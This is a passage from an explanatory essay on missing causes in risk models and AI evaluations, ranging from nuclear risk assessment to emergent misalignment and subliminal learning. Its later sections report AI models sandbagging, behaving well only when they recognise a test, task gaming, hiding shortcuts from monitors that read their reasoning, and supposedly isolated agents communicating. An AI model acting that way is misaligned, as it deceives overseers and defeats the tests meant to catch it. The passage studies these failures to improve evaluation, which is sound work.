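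When proofs take little effort to produce, known omissions are much easier to repair. When somebody points out the sensor delay, engineers can add it to the model and soon have a new proof. They can also extend proofs to code that was once too tedious to verify. Fonseca and colleagues thought that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the bugs they found in the connecting code.

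Engineers can also use proofs to test a specification. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value, which showed that IronFleet's specification was too weak. If proofs took little effort, engineers could run thousands of such checks, but a person or an AI system would still have to recognise which results were unacceptable.

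Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help prove theorems, but he expected modelling the world and specifying what people want to be harder. Faster proofs do not settle that concern. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with these tasks too, by criticising specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

Making proofs easier to produce could also make an incomplete specification more dangerous. IronFleet's human programmers included a safeguard against repeated requests even though the specification did not require one. An AI system trained to write the fastest code that passes verification might well omit the safeguard, because checking for repeats slows the code and the proof succeeds without the check.

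## Threat models and risk estimates that omit a cause

Engineers can rarely prove that a reactor or a rocket is safe, so they estimate how likely it is to fail. The usual method is *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts list the ways an accident could happen, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the results. The total leaves out any accident that is not on the list.

### Adding up the scenarios

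Each scenario starts with an initiating event, such as a power cut, and continues through the further failures that turn it into an accident. If initiating event $i$ happens $f_i$ times a year, and $p_{i1}, p_{i2}, \dots$ are the probabilities of the later failures, each given the ones before it, the expected number of accidents a year is

$$F = \sum_i f_i\, p_{i1}\, p_{i2} \cdots$$

Suppose analysts list two ways for the core of an invented reactor to melt.

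| Scenario | Calculation | Core melts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails, both diesel generators fail, and workers do not restore power in time | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.000010 |
| A pipe breaks and the emergency cooling fails | 0.0005 × 0.01 | 0.000005 |

The total is 0.000015, or one core melt in about 67,000 years. But suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts the outside power and submerges both generators, along with the equipment the workers would need. The core then melts about once in 8,700 years, nearly eight times as often as the analysts calculated.

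A wide enough range for the generators' failure rate could hide this mistake. If the analysts allowed for each generator failing up to 17% of the time, the top of their range would cover the true total. The owner might then buy better generators, but the flood would disable those too.

### Three kinds of uncertainty in the nuclear guidance

Drouin and colleagues' guidance for the US nuclear regulator treats wrong values and missing causes differently. It covers *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The risk calculation already includes the randomness of events such as power cuts.

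*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the inputs, such as how often a pump fails or an operator makes a mistake. Analysts give each input a probability distribution, then *propagate* the uncertainty by drawing a value for every input, calculating the total, and repeating this many times. The result is a distribution of totals, and the regulator usually compares its mean with a limit.

Propagating uncertainty matters because uncertainty can raise the mean. Suppose both generators are of the same type, and that type fails either 2% or 8% of the time, with equal probability. The average is 5%, as in the table, but the average chance that both fail is $(0.02^2 + 0.08^2)/2 = 0.0034$, which is higher than $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The power-cut scenario is therefore 36% more likely than the table implies. Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to check for this effect whenever they use the same data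 to estimate several inputs.

*Model uncertainty* arises when experts have several reasonable ways to describe something but don't agree on which is right. For example, they disagree about how the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps behave after losing cooling. Analysts usually choose one description, then repeat the calculation with credible alternatives to see whether the decision would change.

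*Completeness uncertainty* comes from causes of accidents that the assessment leaves out. Analysts may know about the omission, as when a plant has no earthquake analysis or its assessment doesn't cover accidents while the reactor is shut down. Propagating input uncertainties can't account for a missing cause, because the assessment has no input for it.

Analysts can add the missing cause, or they can narrow the decision so that the cause doesn't affect it. If an assessment omits fires, for example, the owner can leave equipment that protects against fire unchanged. Analysts can also show that the missing cause is too small to matter. Sometimes this is obvious, as with an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Otherwise they calculate an upper limit. For a fire in one room, they might take the highest plausible frequency, assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there, and ignore the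 sprinklers. If that gives one fire in 500 years, and the equipment elsewhere would fail to protect the core in one of every 10,000 such fires, then fires there add at most 0.0000002 core melts a year, about 1% of the total in the table.

Such a limit has to include the worst credible outcome, which the guidance defines as one that is "capable of being believed by relevant experts" and has a sound technical basis. Experts can't judge whether an outcome is credible if they haven't thought of it. Most suspension bridge engineers in 1938, for example, would have left flutter out of an upper limit. The guidance therefore leaves unrecognised causes to other means, such as safety margins.

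### What accidents later revealed

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the risk from all causes early in a technology's life with the risk from causes understood at the time, to estimate how much risk an assessment misses.

| Technology | Total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | about 10 |
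| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | about 5 |
| Nuclear reactors | about 4 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

The Delta was based on an earlier rocket, the Thor, whose failures had already exposed many of the causes. The Soviet Union developed the Soyuz and Molniya under extreme time pressure.

The Shuttle figure comes from an analysis made with hindsight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk of earlier flights, and put the first flight's chance of killing its crew at about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then lowered the probabilities of debris strikes and solid rocket booster failure to estimate what analysts would have calculated without the lessons of the two fatal accidents, Challenger (the 25th flight) and Columbia.

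Those lowered probabilities show that much of the error in the Shuttle's risk estimate was in the values. In a longer version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues describe both accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before Challenger that the boosters' rubber seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that falling foam could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded. A wide enough range on the two probabilities would have included the true risk.

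The reactor record is better evidence about missing causes. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full assessment of this kind, estimated the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years with three core-melt accidents, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. Two of these involved factors outside the assessment. The control room at Three Mile Island lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem, and operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that analysts did not yet model. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk, which gives a rate of one accident per 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction.

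Three accidents are too few to measure a rate precisely. If the prediction of 1 in 20,000 had been exactly right, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in that time. Counting Fukushima's three meltdowns separately, rather than as one accident with one initiating event, would raise the ratio from 4 to nearly 7. The original prediction was also for American reactors, none of which used Chernobyl's design.

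The record also shows that engineers usually find missing causes through failures. Hamlin reports that the Shuttle became little safer over its first 25 flights and improved substantially only after accidents revealed the main dangers. For the launch vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of losing the vehicle or its crew halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause once a failure had exposed it. People can't learn this way about an accident that must not happen even once.

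### A number for the unknown causes

Since some causes are always missing, Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add an entry for them. Let $P_K$ be the probability of failure from known causes, $P_U$ the probability from unknown ones, and $P_T$ the total. If the two groups of causes are independent, the system survives only if neither produces a failure:

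$$1 - P_T = (1-P_K)(1-P_U), \quad \text{so} \quad P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1-P_K}.$$

If the known causes give a 10% chance of failure and the total is 30%, then $P_U$ is $0.2/0.9$, or about 22%. Everett and Dezfuli replace the 10% and 30% with probability distributions that have those averages, and get an average $P_U$ of 23%. An ordinary assessment is the special case where $P_U$ is zero.

The total risk has to be estimated from something other than the list of scenarios, such as the launch record in the case of rockets. Even mature launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli think it reasonable to doubt that a new design would fail less than once in 500. Suppose an assessment of a new rocket finds a risk of 1 in 2,000, but experience suggests 1 in 200. The formula then attributes nine-tenths of the risk to causes that nobody has listed. It doesn't identify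 those causes, so the engineers know they need a margin but not what to repair.

A technology with little history has no long record from which to estimate its total risk. AI has not caused a global catastrophe in the roughly four years since the release of ChatGPT. Even if the risk had been the same each year, that record would rule out only a yearly risk above 53%, at 95% confidence. The years are also not comparable, because the AI systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022.

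Everett and Dezfuli also let analysts state what fraction of the total risk they believe their assessment has found. If the known risk is 10% and an analyst believes she has found half of the total, the risk from unknown causes, $P_U$, is 11%. If she believes she has found only a fifth, it is 44%. These estimates are only as good as her guess about completeness, but she at least has to state that guess, whereas an ordinary assessment sets $P_U$ to zero without anyone having to defend the choice.

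The risk ratios from rockets and reactors usually can't be applied to AI. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a new technology developed under time pressure may carry about four times as much unknown or underappreciated risk as known risk. But they add that their ratios do not apply when analysts have knowingly left out important sources of risk, as is usual with AI.

### Ranges and missing scenarios in AI risk models

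European rules already expect developers of the most advanced AI models to model the risks using "state of the art" methods, which the rules do not define. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), is one of the most detailed proposals. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of groups that attack, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does.

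Suppose 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $30 million. Experts also give a lowest and a highest plausible value for each input. If they think each group could make 10 to 40 attempts a year with AI, the estimate runs from $15 million to $60 million. A computer combines all the ranges by repeatedly drawing a random value from each, as in a nuclear assessment.

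*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. Experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chance of success. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

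The ranges cover the inputs to the nine scenarios, but not the choice of scenarios. The methodology's example lists of attackers, targets and attack types give 560 combinations, which the researchers narrow down by looking at past attacks and removing implausible cases. Each chosen scenario represents a wider group, so the estimate may still include the risk from a combination that was left out. But if the other 551 combinations went uncounted and carried on average 1% as much risk as the average chosen scenario, the estimate would miss 38% of the total.

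Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours familiar attacks and could miss, for example, an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a new kind of AI worm. They consider the omission defensible for a forecast of the next 12 months because they expect such attacks to be a small part of the risk over that period.

Routes can also be missing within a scenario. Suppose attackers can get into a company's network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, each with a 10% chance of success. Their overall chance is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%. Such models often include a *leak* term for unlisted routes, and a leak of 10% would raise the result to 27%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, but state that they have probably not included every route. The leak corresponds to $P_U$ in Everett and Dezfuli's formula, and its value is hard to choose for the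 same reason.

Adding detail to a risk model can make omitted causes a bigger problem. An expert who estimates how often attackers get into a network can draw on experience of every way they have done so, including ways she would not think to list. If analysts split the question into separate routes, she can estimate only the routes they name. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when choosing its parts would add more error than it removes. A single broad estimate can cover an unnamed cause, just as the household robot's uncertainty about one overall value could cover the letters in the shed.

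They also tested whether expert review would catch mistakes. They falsified three of a model's 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, then sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that review can catch wrong values, though it comes from only one expert. To test whether review also catches missing causes, they would have had to delete a route and see whether the expert noticed.

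One of the omissions they identify could affect every scenario at once. Their estimates depend on tests of what AI systems can do, and assume those tests are accurate. If the testers failed to bring out a system's full abilities, or if the system deliberately performed badly, every estimate based on those tests would be too low. They expect this possibility would matter more than any other input in a model that included it.

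*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such methods. The participants concluded that many current AI risk models may in effect give only a lower limit on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. This holds only if the models do not overestimate the risk from the scenarios they include. A lower limit can help a company compare two defences, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Researchers also can't check the estimates against historical records, as insurers do with flood models, because the catastrophes have not happened.

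Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and trusting the results more where the models agree. As with ensembles of reward models, this works for errors that differ from one model to the next. Analysts who start from the same public catalogue of attackers' methods may all leave out the same attack, and their models would then agree on a total that is too low. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting instead from an AI system's abilities and working forward to possible harms, which makes analysts less dependent on a list of familiar attacks.

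### Two causes that researchers had not expected

Two experiments on training language models show what a missing cause can look like. Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. Besides writing insecure code, the trained model began to give malicious advice and to argue that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about half. A developer might have expected insecure code and put a range on how often the model would write it, without considering that the training could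 also affect conversations unrelated to code.

The insecure code alone does not explain why the model became broadly malicious. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without this change. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. An estimate of how much insecure code the model would write, however high, would not have covered its statements about enslaving humans.

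Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that traits can pass from one model to another through unrelated data. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" 12% of the time, while the trained copy did so more than 60% of the time.

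The same thing happened with a more dangerous trait. After training on insecure code had made a model malicious, the researchers had it write number sequences and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining sequences still gave malicious answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for a model trained on numbers from an ordinary source.

Suppose a developer uses an older model to write training data for a new one, and the threat model lists only one danger, that a filter will miss harmful texts. If the filter misses one harmful text in a thousand, the developer can estimate the risk, allow for a higher miss rate, or build a better filter. With a perfect filter, the estimated risk is zero. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, people reading the numbers would have found nothing harmful to remove, so no filter error rate could explain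 the result.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different parameters, which suggests that the numbers carry patterns specific to one model's parameters rather than information any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs never moves the second further from the first, whatever the outputs are about. Developers can therefore record which model generated their data and check whether it started from the same parameters as the model they are training.

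Both effects are now known, and researchers can measure their strength under different conditions. A developer can therefore include them in a risk model with a range of values, as engineers did with aerodynamic damping after Tacoma. But the developer still has to test for them on the kinds of tasks where they appear. Someone who tested Betley and colleagues' model only on programming tasks could have measured its rate of insecure code very precisely and still missed its malicious answers on other subjects.

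## Evaluations that omit something that matters in use

An evaluation uses a sample of questions or tasks to estimate how a system will behave in use. The sample may happen to be easier or harder than usual, and statisticians know how to allow for that. Suppose a model gets 90% right on a test of 500 independent questions. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the score, is

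$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 87.4% to 92.6%, and more questions would narrow it.

### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that most developers printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. He gave formulas for intervals like the one above. He treated the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of questions, so the interval is for the model's average score over that population.

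The simple formula is too optimistic when questions come in groups. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to get several of them wrong. If every passage has $m$ questions and the scores within a passage have a correlation of $\rho$, Miller's general formula multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 50 passages, ten questions on each and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the 90% score rises from 1.3 points to 2.6. If the testers kept adding questions about the same 50 passages, the simple formula would give a standard error close to zero, but the true standard error would never fall below 2.3 points. On the reading test DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44.

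So an error bar can itself omit a phenomenon. This one is easy to add, because testers know which questions share a passage.

The practice of reporting uncertainty has spread slowly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced tests of language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Some authors now have to complete a checklist. The one attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) covers error bars and the sources of variation behind them, such as the split between training and test data or the random starting point of training. Its examples all concern variation within an experiment, not differences between the experiment and the world.

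### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would give 3,000 harmful answers over a million queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of the same sample. A query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one if someone asked again, so they estimate the probability that it would, which they call its *elicitation probability*. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Write $Q(n)$ for the level that only one query in $n$ reaches. For large $n$ their method assumes that

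$$\ln\frac{1}{Q(n)} = C\,n^{-k},$$

and it estimates the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks it by a third of its remaining size.

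| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this method on queries that asked Anthropic's models for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average queries.

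Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution. Anyone who applies Miller's formulas and reads a score as a prediction about use likewise assumes that the queries in use come from his population of questions. Jones and colleagues add that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may start using it in new settings as it improves.

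### Wrong proportions and missing categories

A test can contain different kinds of questions in different proportions from those found in use. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones right, for a score of 90%. If four-fifths of the questions in use are hard, its accuracy in use will be 85.2%. The proportion of hard questions is a misestimated parameter. Anyone who learns the true proportion can reweight the scores without rerunning the test, and even someone who doesn't know it can say that the accuracy is between 82% and 98%.

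Dietterich's insect program had no way to answer "none of these", and its test left out the items that needed that answer. If leaves, twigs and unfamiliar species made up 30% of a real sample, the program would get all of them wrong, and its accuracy would fall from 90% to 63%. Reweighting the test results can't correct for this, because they include no score for such items.

If a test's expected score differs from the true figure in use by a gap $g$, the typical error of a test with $n$ questions is

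$$\sqrt{g^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the expected score on the test. For the insects, $g$ is 27 points. The typical error is 27.0 points with 500 photographs, and it is still 27.0 points with 50,000.

### The quality that a test claims to measure

Psychologists, who can't measure intelligence or personality directly, use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the 445 papers for it. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition, as is common for qualities like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence that their test was valid. These percentages are rough because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately often. The review also left out tests that companies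 had released without peer review.

One example is the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It does not allow calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on AIME problems would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Adding every past AIME problem to the test would not fix this, because those problems also lack large numbers.

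Tests can also include something that does not matter in use. About a fifth of the tests in the review required answers in a particular format, so a model could reason correctly and still lose marks for formatting. Memorization, by contrast, can raise a score. Models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, than on the originals, probably because their training data had included some of the test.

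*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (*convergent validity*), and the pattern should distinguish mathematics from other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The simplest model behind the check writes model $i$'s score on test $j$ as

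$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij},$$

where $f_i$ is the hidden ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. A test that measures something different from its neighbours will stand out. But if every test in the collection avoids large numbers, they can agree perfectly about an ability that does not include handling them.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

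Omissions in safety tests can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. By 2025, leading language models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Many people worried that the models would let novices make dangerous viruses. A risk model based on those scores would have produced a high estimate.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading language models, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials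 to use.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Before the results were known, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted on average that 27% of the first group and 12% of the second would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much the help would improve their performance.

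The written tests left out hands-on skill and the novice user. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. The models' answers also caused some of the trouble, since they often included the wrong materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. A thousand more written questions would have measured the models' knowledge more precisely, but they still wouldn't have tested the participants' hands-on skill.

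The trial, by contrast, could have used a larger sample. Only nine people completed the core tasks. If language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have taken roughly 600 novices. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

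The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case, and think novices with better models, more practice or specialised tools might do better.

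### Tools and effort

Testers usually know about specialised tools, for example, but leave them out anyway. The GSM8K team gave its own model a calculator during testing so that arithmetic errors would not obscure its reasoning. Bean and colleagues would prefer to build such help into the test, because otherwise two teams can get different scores from the same model by setting it up differently. A person using the model may have a different set-up from either team, with a search engine and a program that runs code.

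The amount a model reasons before it answers can also vary. Google Cloud lets developers who build on its models set this amount, with a low level for quick replies and a high level for problems with many steps. Evaluators may learn little from a score at the low level about what a determined user could get at the high one.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, testers who try it once will probably record it as safe, but a person who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of getting at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found many such low-probability queries among attempts that at first seemed to have failed.

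Testers can turn each of these omissions into a parameter by reporting scores with and without a tool, at several levels of effort, and for different numbers of attempts. Tools that nobody has built yet are harder to allow for, and a capable model is likely to be in use for months while people build new tools for it.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and no setting in the test directly controls this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, includes signs that a model was aware of being evaluated among its measures.

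Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $p_{\text{use}}$ of real cases, recognises a fraction $r$ of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The rate of misbehaviour in tests will be

$$p_{\text{test}} = (1-r)\,p_{\text{use}}.$$

If a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but recognises a fraction $r = 0.9$ of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%. If they know $r$, they can divide by $1 - r = 0.1$ and recover the 5%. Testers who have never thought of recognition in effect set $r$ to zero and report 0.5%, with an error bar that shrinks as they run more tests. If the model recognises every test, they will see no misbehaviour, and knowing $r$ won't help because they would have to divide by zero.

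The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* offers some evidence that a model's beliefs about its situation can change its behaviour. *Task gaming* means getting credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether it could get points for partial success. Holding such beliefs is not the same as recognising a test. But oversight and grading are among the things most likely to differ between a test and ordinary use, so a model with this disposition could pass the test and still misbehave in use.

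Testers might estimate $r$ by reading a model's written reasoning and counting how often it mentions being in a test. The estimate will be too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this a boon for safety researchers, though its title already gives the drawback. In October 2026 Google published an example of how training can make the drawback worse. Its researchers analysed a training run in which the process that set the rewards could see the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report:

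| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A tester who read only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions reflect how many the model took, the number it took without mentioning them in its reasoning roughly quadrupled.

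Counting mentions measures shortcuts reliably only while the model mentions a steady share of them, and here that share changed during training. The fall in mentions was real, so reading ten times as many transcripts would only have made the 61% figure more precise. Google's researchers found the discrepancy because they also examined the solutions, a different kind of data. In a comparable run where the process that set the rewards had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The run with that pressure was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

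### Runs that were not separate

Testers who run many copies of a model usually count each run as a separate observation, as in Miller's simple formula. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

When runs can influence one another, adding more of them may provide hardly any new information. By the formula for grouped questions, if every pair of runs has scores correlated at 0.1, 1,200 runs provide about as much information as ten independent runs, and so do a million. A tester who assumed the runs were independent would calculate a standard error 11 times too small for the 1,200 runs and more than 300 times too small for the million.

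## Noticing that something is missing and adding it

If no setting of a model's parameters reproduces the data, the model probably lacks something. This kind of test can reveal an omission before anyone has thought of its cause, but it is much weaker when nobody knows what to look for.

Suppose each measurement of the simple machine's output has a typical error of 0.25 units. At efforts up to 4, friction bends the true curve away from the best straight line by only about 0.05 units. An analyst who suspects friction can add a term for it and test whether the term is zero. She needs about 240 measurements for an 80% chance of detecting the friction. An analyst with no particular suspicion can only check whether the points scatter around the line more than measurement error explains, and he needs about 11,000 measurements for the same chance.

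### Corrections that a robot cannot explain

The test that Milli and colleagues proposed for missing features checks whether any weights explain a person's orders. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a similar check for a robot arm that people guide by hand. The robot uses the usual model of choice, in which a person makes a movement $x$ with a probability proportional to

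$$e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top \Phi(x)},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ lists the movement's features and $\theta$ says how much the person dislikes each one. Here a larger $\beta$ means that people's choices follow the robot's features more closely. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. This robot estimates it together with $\theta$, and a low value under every $\theta$ is a sign that its features can't explain what the person did.

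Twelve people each moved the robot arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every set of weights.

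The robot can also use this check while it works. If someone pushes the arm, it calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. With $u$ for the actual push, $u^*$ for the smallest one, and $k$ and $\lambda$ constant, its confidence is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}.$$

Suppose the robot knows only about height, and someone pushes with a strength of 5. If she pushes almost straight down, a push of 4.9 might have lowered the arm as far, so the difference in the formula is about 1. If she is turning the cup upright and lowers the arm slightly by accident, a push of 1 might have been enough. The difference is then 24, and the robot's confidence is 24 times lower than in the first case.

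The robot then scales its learning by the probability that the push concerned a feature it has. An ordinary robot would conclude from the second push that she wants the cup lower. In a study with 12 more people, the cautious robot did about as well as the ordinary one when it had the relevant feature. When it lacked the feature, its movements stayed significantly closer to what the researchers had asked for, and people reported less unintended learning. But they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task, because it had learned only to ignore the correction. The method detects that something is missing but not what it is, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

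### Monitors for verified systems

Engineers can run the same kind of check on a machine that they have proved safe. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors automatically from the verified model. Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most $m$, its level is $x$, and a controller sets the flow $f$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The model says that the level changes at exactly the rate $f$, so the tank is safe if the controller always chooses

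$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}.$$

A *controller monitor* checks each chosen flow against this limit. A *model monitor* checks whether the new level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time, allowing for small errors. If either check fails, a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe takes over. Checking only whether the tank had overflowed would detect the problem too late to prevent it.

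In a simulation with $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, after 4 seconds the controller chose a flow that was too high, and the controller monitor replaced it. From 12 to 14 seconds, an extra 0.05 units of water a second entered the tank. The controller's choices during those two seconds were all correct, so a monitor that checked only those choices would have missed the problem. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the level was 0.1 higher than the model predicted. It would have reacted the same way to rain, a stuck valve or a second pipe, whether or not the engineers had thought of them.

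By 14 seconds the extra water was already in the tank, and the fallback worked only because there was still room. A third monitor therefore accounts for unmodelled inflow in advance. If engineers assume that this inflow is at most $\delta$, the monitor permits only flows up to $(m-x)/\varepsilon - \delta$. With a level of 0.8 and $\delta = 0.05$, the highest permitted flow is 0.05. If the extra inflow is actually 0.2, the level reaches $0.8 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1.3$, and the tank overflows before the next check. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if reality can differ from the model without limit. They suggest revising a model whose monitor often raises an alarm, but an engineer has to work out what to add.

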